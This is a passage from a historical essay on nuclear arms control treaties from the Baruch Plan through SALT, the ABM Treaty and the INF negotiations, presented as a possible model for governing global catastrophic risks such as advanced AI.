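# Nuclear Arms Control Treaties as a Model for Managing Global Catastrophic Risk Without a World Government

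## Treaties between rivals as an alternative to world government

Nuclear arms control treaties are agreements in which potential enemies accept limits on the kinds, numbers or use of their nuclear weapons. They need not require disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union (after 1991, Russia) concluded the best-known treaties between 1963 and 2010, some of them together with many other states. No court or police force had authority over the parties. Each government monitored the other as well as it could, and each could withdraw. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, up to and including human extinction. A world government is a single authority able to make rules for all states and enforce them, by force if necessary. In 1945, several of the most famous writers on the atomic bomb thought that only a world authority could deal with the danger. The treaties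 are probably the fullest record of hostile powers trying to lower a global catastrophic risk without a world government, and people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence now look to that record for a model.

### The call for a world authority, 1945–46

Bertrand Russell was still writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) when he learned of the attack on Nagasaki. He expected the American monopoly to be brief, with the Soviet Union and Britain soon building bombs of their own. He thought a war in which both sides had atomic bombs would destroy every large city on each side, and concluded that either war or civilisation had to end. To end war, he wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and armed forces strong enough to guard both.

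Russell then called his own proposal Utopian because he thought neither Washington nor Moscow would pool its arms. Each would insist on keeping the means to exterminate a rival it did not trust. His fallback was that America could use its few years of superiority to force disarmament on every country outside a close alliance with it, which he expected to take one or two short wars. Perkins (1994) divides what Russell went on to advocate into an unconditional call for war on the Soviet Union and a conditional one, which depended on whether Moscow would accept world government or international control of atomic energy.

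Albert Einstein reached the same conclusion with less strategic reasoning. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quoted him as saying in 1945, "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable." He wanted the United States to offer the secret of the bomb to a world government with the Soviet Union among its founders, and to withhold it from the United Nations, which was not a world government. In a text in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, he conceded that any government is evil to some extent but said war was the far greater evil. He argued that if states did not create a world government by agreement, one power would eventually create it by conquest.

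In *The Atomic Issue*, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) pointed out that handing the secret of the bomb to a commission would not contain it, because physicists everywhere had known the scientific principles for years and only a fraction of the process was secret. Control would therefore have to apply to uranium, plants and finished bombs. Russell came to think that inspecting these might stop the manufacture of bombs in peacetime. According to The Spectator (1947), he asked what would stop it once a war had begun, and his answer was still a world government.

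Political scientists call the absence of any authority above states "anarchy". Robert Jervis explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, under anarchy, a policy of cooperation that benefits everyone if the others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. States that want the same outcome can therefore fail to reach it, and they know this in advance. A world government would remove the cause of this problem, if the great powers could be persuaded to set one up.

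### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Governments came closest to trying this in 1946. The United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission that January, and the American government developed its position through a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. Leneice Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the consultants opposed relying on inspection. They wanted an international body to own and run the dangerous plants and leave the safe activities to states. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly adviser to earlier presidents, to present the American case. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch added the threat of sanctions.

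*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), a speech to the commission on 14 June, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium and thorium supplies, and would license and inspect the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives. This arrangement was meant to make cheating easy to recognise. An inspector at a nationally owned plant has to judge what the owner intends to do with the product, but if only the Authority may lawfully run such a plant, any other plant is itself a violation.

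Baruch's harder demand was that no country be able to veto punishment in atomic matters. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, so a great power caught building bombs could block its own punishment. Baruch wanted the veto removed because he thought there would be too little time for a long debate. A state that seized one of the Authority's plants on its territory might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Analysts now call such a move breakout, meaning a rapid or secret step beyond agreed limits to gain an advantage before others can respond.

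The plan was to take effect in stages. The United States would wait until the control system was working and the penalties were set before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its know-how.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union with a draft convention that reversed the order. According to a declassified American summary in the document collection of the advocacy group ICAAD, states would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, and the veto would stay. Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations, according to *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that July in Papers Past.

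The Soviet position on that point did change. Stalin's papers, as summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By then the two sides disagreed less about whether to allow foreign inspectors than about who could punish violations and who had to make concessions first. Each side's plan would have left the other vulnerable partway through. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and surrender its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories, at a time when it was bringing its army home from Europe.

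At the end of December the commission backed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote worthless. Talks dragged on until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

Better diplomacy probably could not have saved the plan. Wu faults the American side for relying too heavily on a technical design and attending too little to what Moscow needed. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the no-veto clause "unrealistic" within days of the speech. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was an interested party, but the crash programme supports his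 account, and Russell's guess of August 1945 looks about right.

### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

Official disarmament talks in the 1950s still nominally aimed at a world in which only an international force would have arms. A group of American strategists abandoned that goal. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the alternative in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, intended to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less expensive to prepare for.

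*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay first published in 1960, argues that Washington and Moscow could both lose a war, so a gain for one was not always a loss for the other. Both wanted to avoid a war that began with a false alarm, and neither wanted a third country to drag it into one. Both might also save money if neither bought weapons that would only cancel each other out. Schelling thought that none of this required trust and that pretending to trust would get in the way. He compared his scheme to the old practice of hostile rulers exchanging hostages.

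He also put the same sceptical questions to advocates of a world authority. An international police force with nuclear weapons might be open to surprise attack, and its members might not agree on a terrible response to a small violation. Total disarmament would not prevent a new arms race, which might be more violent because it started from nothing. Ten hidden bombs could be decisive in a world that had officially abolished them, though they matter little between states that have thousands each.

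Schelling looked to reciprocity for enforcement, with each side keeping a restraint while the other does and dropping it when the other cheats. For example, when he wrote, the two powers had apparently tested no nuclear weapons for some time, despite having no treaty or inspection rights, and each would probably have resumed testing if the other had. How well this sanction works in practice has to be judged from what happened later.

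### The security dilemma and strategic stability

The theory depends on the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. When they respond in kind, the first state may end up worse off than before. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, describes how this becomes dangerous in a crisis. If striking first gives a large advantage and war already looks likely, even a peaceful government may attack because it expects to be attacked if it doesn't. Its rival can reason the same way, so it also has cause to hurry.

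Strategists' remedy was the second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and still retaliate. Missile submarines are the standard example because they are very hard for an enemy to find. If both sides have such forces, neither can save its own cities by shooting first. This condition, called mutual vulnerability, supports strategic stability, in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Schelling openly acknowledged that this reverses the usual moral judgment, since a weapon that can destroy cities but cannot hit the enemy's missiles becomes more reassuring than one that can hit them.

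Counting weapons does not show whether a balance is stable. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in fixed silos, and each attacking warhead has an independent chance *p* of destroying its target. If the attacker sends *n* warheads at each silo, the expected share of silos that survives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one warhead per missile and *p* = 0.5, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 50 silos and has no missiles left, while its enemy still has about 50. Now suppose each missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets, a system called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), and *p* rises to 0.9. The attacker can then send two warheads at every silo using only 20 missiles. About one silo survives, and the attacker still has 80 missiles in reserve. Each side therefore has a strong reason to fire first, even though both start with the same 100 missiles as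 in the first case.

A missile defence can do similar damage, although it looks harmless. A shield that can stop 50 warheads would make little difference to an attack by 1,000, but it would stop all 50 that a rival might still launch after being struck first. The rival therefore has to ask whether the shield is meant to stop its attack or its retaliation.

Schelling admitted that such judgements go out of date quickly. A satellite that gives warning of attack one year may help an attacker choose targets the next. *What History Can Teach* (James Cameron, 2020) recounts that by 1985 Schelling was complaining that negotiators kept haggling over numbers of weapons while accuracy and warheads per target did the real harm. Cameron doubts that stability was ever the treaties' only purpose. He argues that the superpowers also used them to contain the quarrel over Germany and to stop other countries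 from getting nuclear weapons, which protected the superpowers' dominance as well as the peace.

Jervis argues that first-strike advantage is only one cause of war, and that some wars begin because an aggressive state meets too little resistance. Fear and mutual threats explain the war of 1914 on one common reading, but not the war of 1939, which came after conciliation had failed. If the adversary is an aggressive state, making its missiles safe from attack may be the wrong policy. Very stable forces might also weaken an American threat to use nuclear weapons in defence of allies, though Jervis answers that any fighting between nuclear powers could escalate by accident, and that this danger is itself a deterrent. He adds that arms control made its greatest progress when Mikhail Gorbachev changed the Soviet system from within, which suggests that a lack of good theory had not been the main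 obstacle. Modern critics argue that treaties of this kind leave too much risk in place, because they stabilise the balance of terror without ending it.

### What the treaties count, and how

Most of the treaties limit delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear warheads to a target) or launchers (the silos, submarine tubes or vehicles that fire missiles). These are easier to monitor than warheads because a silo or a submarine under construction is large and stays in view for years, while a warhead is small enough to fit in a shed.

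Verification is the collection and judgement of evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The least intrusive form uses national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring by satellite, radar and signals interception, which doesn't require permission to enter another country. Later treaties added data exchange, in which the parties regularly declare the number, type and location of the items the treaty limits, and on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit places where a state makes, keeps or destroys those items. In states without nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for and inspects nuclear material under its safeguards. None of these methods is certain to catch every violation, but they have to catch a large one early enough for the other side to respond before the breakout gives the violator an advantage.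 This is the same 12-month problem Baruch faced, but without the Authority he proposed to solve it.

| Treaty | Signed | Parties | What it limited | How the parties checked it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | US, Soviet Union, Britain; later over 100 others | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | National technical means | In force |
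| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Nearly all states; not India, Pakistan or Israel | Possession of nuclear weapons by any party beyond the five recognised nuclear powers | IAEA safeguards | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | US, Soviet Union | Numbers of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines | National technical means | Expired 1977 |
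| ABM Treaty | 1972 | US, Soviet Union | Missile defences: two sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | National technical means | Ended 2002, when the US withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | US, Soviet Union | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Data exchange, on-site inspection, national technical means | Ended 2019, when the US withdrew |
| START I | 1991 | US, Soviet Union; then Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles a side | Data exchange, on-site inspection, national technical means | Expired 2009 |
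| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Most states | All nuclear explosions | Worldwide monitoring stations; on-site inspection once in force | Never entered into force |
| New START | 2010 | US, Russia | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles a side | Data exchange, on-site inspection, national technical means | Expired February 2026 |

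## SALT I and the ABM Treaty, with limits checked by satellite

The first treaties to limit the superpowers' long-range nuclear forces came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In 1964 the United States had proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union refused, officially because a freeze would have required inspectors on Soviet soil. Sidney Graybeal, who took part in the SALT negotiations for the United States, suggested another reason in a secret hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979): the Soviet Union was behind in 1964, and each side prefers to negotiate from strength.

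By 1969 the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States. It was still adding intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles that can reach the other superpower, while the United States had stopped. According to Cameron, Soviet leaders wanted to use this new strength to gain diplomatic standing, and President Nixon wanted to halt their programme before it overtook America's.

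Satellites had meanwhile removed the need for inspectors, at least for some weapons. Graybeal recalled that American planners switched in about 1966 from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because satellites could count launchers far more easily than missiles, which can be stored in warehouses. He thought better monitoring made the SALT agreements possible.

Missile defence was the other reason for the talks. A defender needs at least one interceptor for every incoming warhead, while an attacker with MIRVs can add up to ten warheads, plus decoys that the defender must also shoot at, by building one more missile. The defender will probably run out of money first. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued in 1967 that missile defences would set off an arms race, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this. Within a few years Moscow was keener than Washington to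 limit defences, because it feared American technology. Nixon's anti-ballistic missile (ABM) programme survived a Senate vote in August 1969 by a margin of one. He wanted to trade it for a halt to the Soviet missile build-up, while Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences and resisted American terms on offensive weapons. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to deal with both together.

### The Interim Agreement and its unequal ceilings

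Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One, the Interim Agreement, covered offensive missiles and was to last five years. Its first article barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) gives no launcher total. The ceiling was whatever each side already had or was building, so each had to rely on its own count of the other's silos. A protocol set numbers for submarines. The ICBM totals below are Cameron's.

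| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,056 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, existing or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, if the side scrapped older launchers in exchange | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Before any exchanges, the agreement allowed the Soviet Union 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,712, a Soviet advantage of about 38 per cent. The United States accepted this for several reasons. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had far more. American missiles were also getting MIRVs, and the Nixon administration told critics that the United States would have about 3,200 MIRV warheads when the agreement expired in 1977. Above all, the Soviet Union was building launchers while the United States was not, and Congress was unwilling to pay for a new race, so a freeze stopped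 a Soviet programme with little effect on American plans.

Soviet leaders could also see the numbers as fair, or even too low. Their chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, argued that British and French submarines should count toward the American total, and that American submarine bases abroad gave the United States a further advantage. The American delegation rejected both arguments. The two sides could still sign because they didn't have to agree on why the numbers were fair.

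The agreement barred either side from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides could not agree on what counted as "heavy". The Americans wanted a definition by size. When the Soviet delegation refused, the United States announced on the last day of the talks that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much bigger than the light missile it replaced and carried six warheads. This did not break the agreement, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition. Graybeal concluded that Soviet officials cared about the letter of an agreement and that one-sided statements did not bind them.

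Senator Henry Jackson accused Nixon of giving away too much, and Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts. Congress approved the agreement but asked that any later treaty set equal levels for both sides.

### The ABM Treaty

The other document signed in Moscow, the ABM Treaty, had no end date. It prohibited either country from building a missile defence of its whole territory. Each side could defend two areas, its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptors and 100 launchers in each. The areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says this distance was meant to keep them from becoming a regional shield. A 1974 protocol allowed each side only one area. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down within a year of finishing it.

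A hundred interceptors could not have protected either country from a large missile attack. If the Soviet Union had fired one missile from each of its 740 submarine launchers, and every American interceptor had destroyed one, 640 would have remained. So each side kept its ability to retaliate, and neither needed to build more missiles to get past the other's defence.

The negotiators also worried about breakout. A factory could produce interceptors out of sight, but the large radars a nationwide defence would need took years to build in the open. The treaty, as given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, therefore restricts radars in great detail. Under Article VI, new early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they could detect a missile attack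 but were of little use for defending the interior. The treaty also banned several shortcuts to a larger defence, such as mobile, sea-based and space-based systems, launchers that fire several interceptors at once, and equipment for rapid reloading.

Either side could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States formally stated in May 1972 that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could be such an event. No such agreement was in force by 1977, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another 25 years.

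### Rules to protect spying

The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement had nearly identical verification articles. Each began by letting both sides use their own national technical means to check the other, in a manner consistent with international law. Neither text mentions satellites, but everyone involved knew that the phrase included them. The Soviet Union, which had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 for photographing its territory, now accepted in a treaty that the United States would photograph that territory from space.

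Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. It could still develop anti-satellite weapons, but it could not use them on satellites that were checking compliance. In 1975 the press accused the Soviet Union of blinding American satellites with lasers, but American analysts traced the light to fires along broken gas pipelines.

Finally, both sides promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Neither had to change its existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. This exception was reasonable, but it left room for argument about what was new and what was deliberate. Soviet concealment increased substantially in 1974. American officials complained, though they said it had not stopped them from verifying either agreement, and by early 1975 they concluded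 that the concealment was no longer expanding. In 1977 they objected to a large net over a missile silo at a Soviet test range. Soviet officials replied that the agreement did not apply to the net, but later removed it.

The United States also faced a complaint about concealment. From 1973, its crews put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos during construction to keep out the weather. The Soviet Union complained that it could not see underneath them. The United States insisted that the shelters were legal, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. Graybeal thought this was the only Soviet complaint with any real basis.

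### Complaints behind closed doors

Such disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the ABM Treaty created. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, and they met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either commissioner could ask for an extra session. The commission worked out procedures for dismantling old launchers and discussed suspected violations, but it could not impose penalties.

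Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, admitted that this conflicted with the American preference for openness but said it had made the exchanges more candid. In private, one government could ask about something odd without the press reporting a violation, and the other could stop doing it without admitting wrongdoing. Privacy also protected intelligence sources. Before the United States raised a complaint, its agencies worked out how to describe the activity without revealing how they had detected it. Graybeal wanted Soviet officials to remain unsure how much American intelligence could detect, because he thought the uncertainty discouraged cheating.

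A typical complaint concerned a Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-5. In 1973 and 1974 American monitors noticed that one of its radars seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty banned tests of air-defence equipment against such missiles, since an anti-aircraft network might otherwise become a missile defence. Soviet officials denied any such test and pointed out that radars could lawfully track missiles for range safety. The tracking stopped soon afterwards. Another complaint concerned silos of an unfamiliar design that the United States had spotted at Soviet missile bases. Moscow said they were control bunkers. American analysts watched them for several years, concluded that they were, and closed the matter in 1977.

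The Soviet Union did break the rules on scrapping old launchers. By early 1976 it had to dismantle 51 to make up for new submarine launchers, but it missed the deadline on 41. It admitted this before the Americans raised it, and agreed not to send any more replacement submarines on sea trials until it had caught up. Further delays followed. In the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*, analysts counted 67 launchers due for complete dismantling by early October 1976 and found at least 39 fully dismantled. At the sites of another 20, little remained except equipment and parts awaiting removal. The delays had little military importance, and Graybeal complained that checking nearly demolished launchers wasted intelligence resources. But the CIA's count shows how closely one country could follow the other's compliance from outside.

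Most of this record comes from American officials who wanted the Senate to approve the next treaty. A press account, *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, reported that the Carter administration published its compliance findings to rebut Melvin Laird, Nixon's former defence secretary, and other opponents. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected Moscow to exploit every ambiguity and continue nearly all of its concealment, but it found the commission valuable when the United States pressed its complaints hard. Critics on the right wanted a tougher standard. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that legalistic defences could be self-defeating if Washington ignored the politics around the negotiations. The critics had a point about the SS-19, which was legal but worried American planners more than any actual breach.

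### Launchers capped, warheads left free

The worst flaw in SALT I was that it limited launchers but not warheads. In the early 1970s the US Navy was fitting its submarines with Poseidon missiles, which carried about ten warheads each. A refitted submarine still counted as 16 launchers under the Interim Agreement, but it could now hit about 160 separate targets. The American ceiling of 1,712 launchers would have allowed 1,712 warheads with one on each launcher, or 17,120 with ten.

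The negotiators knew about MIRVs, and in 1970 each side proposed a ban on terms the other would not accept. The United States wanted on-site inspection, which Moscow refused until the 1980s. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production but allow testing, which would have let it catch up with American technology. A satellite photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so a ban on MIRVs was hard to check by the methods that had made SALT possible. The United States was also ahead and did not much want to stop.

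The American lead in MIRVs soon became a source of worry, because the Soviet Union had more and larger ICBMs and began fitting many of them with MIRVs in the mid-1970s. It eventually had 308 silos for the SS-18, a heavy missile that could carry ten warheads, for a total of 3,080. It would have needed only 211 SS-18s to aim two warheads at each of about 1,050 American silos. This is close to the case in which 20 missiles threaten 100 silos, and both governments had created it without exceeding their launcher ceilings. By the late 1980s each side had more than 10,000 long-range warheads, although neither had more missile launchers than in 1972. START I later assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. A limit on the number of AI chips could leave a similar gap if the chips kept getting faster.

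### SALT II

Brezhnev and President Carter signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, each side could have at most 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined. At most 1,200 of these could be MIRVed missiles, and at most 820 could be MIRVed ICBMs. The treaty also capped the warheads on each type of missile, at ten for a new ICBM. These limits came late and left room for thousands more warheads.

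SALT II settled several older arguments. It defined heavy missiles by weight. It also banned shelters over silos and the encoding of radio data from missile tests when either would impede verification. The two governments exchanged figures for their own forces, which the Soviet Union had never done before. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers, and would have had to scrap about 250 to comply.

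The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to put off the debate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Each government nevertheless said it would not undercut the treaty as long as the other showed the same restraint. Ronald Reagan, who had called the treaty fatally flawed, kept to this policy for most of his first six years as president. In 1985 he retired a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over the limit for MIRVed missiles. In May 1986 he announced that SALT would no longer govern American decisions, citing Soviet violations, and in November the Air Force exceeded the treaty's limits by putting cruise missiles on one more bomber. By then the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it. It had restrained both sides for about seven years without ever becoming law, though its limits were loose enough that neither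 side had to give up much to comply.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. If it was an early-warning radar, it clearly broke Article VI of the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which an agreed statement attached to the treaty permitted. The Americans answered that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and was poorly placed for tracking satellites. It would also close a gap in Soviet coverage of missiles from submarines in the North Pacific.

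The Standing Consultative Commission did not resolve the dispute over the radar. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and his administration later called it a violation outright. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the administration played down the commission's role during Reagan's first term, while public accusations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan wrote that the United States had raised Soviet non-compliance at length in the commission, and that he had raised it himself with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 and 1986, without getting it corrected. Moscow made counter-charges about new American radars outside American territory, in Greenland and Britain. Washington said that it was only modernising older radars that the treaty allowed.

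Progress on the case began in 1987, when Gorbachev's government let a group of American congressmen walk around the unfinished site. It halted construction that October. The United States then insisted it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the Soviets dismantled the radar. In September 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to do so without conditions, and a month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been a clear violation. Soviet crews then took it apart.

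Satellites found the radar years before it could operate, and the treaty regulated radars because they could be detected this early. But satellite images could not establish the radar's purpose, and the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until six years after the discovery. The military danger was small, because a single radar would not have given the Soviet Union a national missile defence. The political damage was greater, because opponents of arms control could point to a real and deliberate violation. American pressure probably helped to end the violation, but it had achieved little before Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and was willing to admit that his predecessors had lied.

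### The American withdrawal

The United States had also been trying to loosen the ABM Treaty. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a defence against ballistic missiles. Two years later his administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of space-based defences if they used new physical principles. This was hard to reconcile with Article V, which prohibited testing any space-based system, and Congress refused to fund tests that relied on the new reading. President Clinton later tried to amend the treaty by agreement. A 1997 deal with Russia would have distinguished permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from the defences the treaty prohibited, but he never sent it to the Senate because he expected it to be rejected.

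President George W. Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. His administration argued that the Cold War was over and that the main danger now came from states such as North Korea, which might use a few missiles for blackmail. A small defence could help against them, but the treaty prohibited even a small defence of the whole country. Bush used the treaty's exit clause without accusing Russia of a violation, and Russia had no legal means of stopping him.

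Opponents replied that even a small shield could weaken Russia's retaliation after an American first strike, and that a future president could enlarge the shield. John Rhinelander, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, predicted that withdrawal would be a "fatal blow" to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

That prediction was wrong, and the defence stayed small for a long time. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 that the treaty had allowed at its one permitted site. They could have done little against Russia's arsenal. President Vladimir Putin said at the time of the withdrawal that it posed no immediate danger to Russia, and three weeks before the withdrawal took effect he signed a new treaty cutting deployed warheads.

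But the day after the withdrawal, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had not yet entered into force. START II would have banned land-based missiles from carrying MIRVs, which SALT I had allowed. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including some designed to get around missile defences, as Russia's answer to the American decision of 2001. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but Putin could use the withdrawal to justify them.

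## The INF Treaty and the first intrusive on-site inspections

SALT I relied on satellites because the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States had been proposing on-site inspection for more than 30 years, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), an official history of the American agency that carried out the inspections. Soviet officials had usually called it a cover for spying, but they dropped the objection in little more than a year, between September 1986 and December 1987. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty then brought American officers into Soviet missile bases and to the gate of a Soviet missile factory.

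### How the Soviet refusal ended

The first concession concerned conventional forces. In September 1986, 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed on rules for military exercises in Europe. The *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (OSCE, 1986) required a country to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A country that suspected a violation could demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspect site that the host has not declared. It had to give reasons, but a dispute about them could not delay the visit. The host had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours, and up to four inspectors could spend two days examining the area from the ground or the air. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Europe Security Pact Approved* that the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of its forces deep inside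 its own territory.

The inspection right agreed at Stockholm was narrow. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, and hosts could close off sensitive installations. Harahan counts only five inspections in 1987, one of them American. Still, Moscow had now accepted inspectors and could hardly refuse them on principle.

The dispute over missiles in Europe began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union started deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in response while offering to negotiate limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The American missiles began to arrive in 1983. One of them, the Pershing II, could reach Soviet targets within minutes. The National Security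 Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the Soviet military supported a treaty because it feared these short flight times.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles worldwide, with none in Europe. Gorbachev also accepted intrusive inspection in principle, according to an official account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). But he would not sign a separate agreement on these missiles while Reagan refused limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative.

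Gorbachev gave up that condition in February 1987. The day before the Politburo agreed, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in a memorandum that only a major new offer would get results from a weakened Reagan in his last two years in office. Gorbachev hoped that a quick treaty would lead to a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons in 1988. Inspection methods had not improved, and he apparently accepted inspectors because refusing them would have blocked agreements he wanted.

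### American second thoughts

In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and the Soviets surprised the Americans by agreeing. In April Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the secretary of state, a more thorough system than Washington was ready for. Time reported that summer that some American hard-liners had seen the demand for inspections as a way to make Moscow reject a treaty. After Moscow agreed, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO governments objected because Soviet inspectors would have the same rights at Western sites, and a Pentagon official said the idea of them in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

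In August the United States cut back its verification plan. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*) that they needed fewer inspections because Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles everywhere, so neither side would keep its 100 warheads. This explanation was sound, though it was also convenient because the cutback met the objections of the FBI and the CIA.

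With a ceiling of 100 warheads, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s. A satellite photograph of one SS-20 would not have proved a violation. American analysts would have had to show that 33 others existed at the same time, which was difficult because the missiles moved around on trucks. Factories, repair depots and training units would also have stayed open, and any of them could have handled extra missiles. Under a total ban, a single SS-20 or test flight is a violation. Schelling's worry about hidden weapons in a disarmed world hardly applied, because each side would keep thousands of long-range warheads.

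The argument for a total ban assumes that monitors can tell banned missiles from permitted ones, but the Soviet Union was still building a long-range missile that looked much like the SS-20. Negotiators therefore returned to the idea of posting inspectors at factory gates, which the Americans had dropped in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987), Soviet officials accepted reciprocal inspections of missile plants in the last minutes of the final bargaining session that November. Negotiators did not revive challenge inspections, and the treaty let inspectors visit only places on an agreed list, so the United States got less access than the Soviet Union had offered.

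### What the treaty abolished

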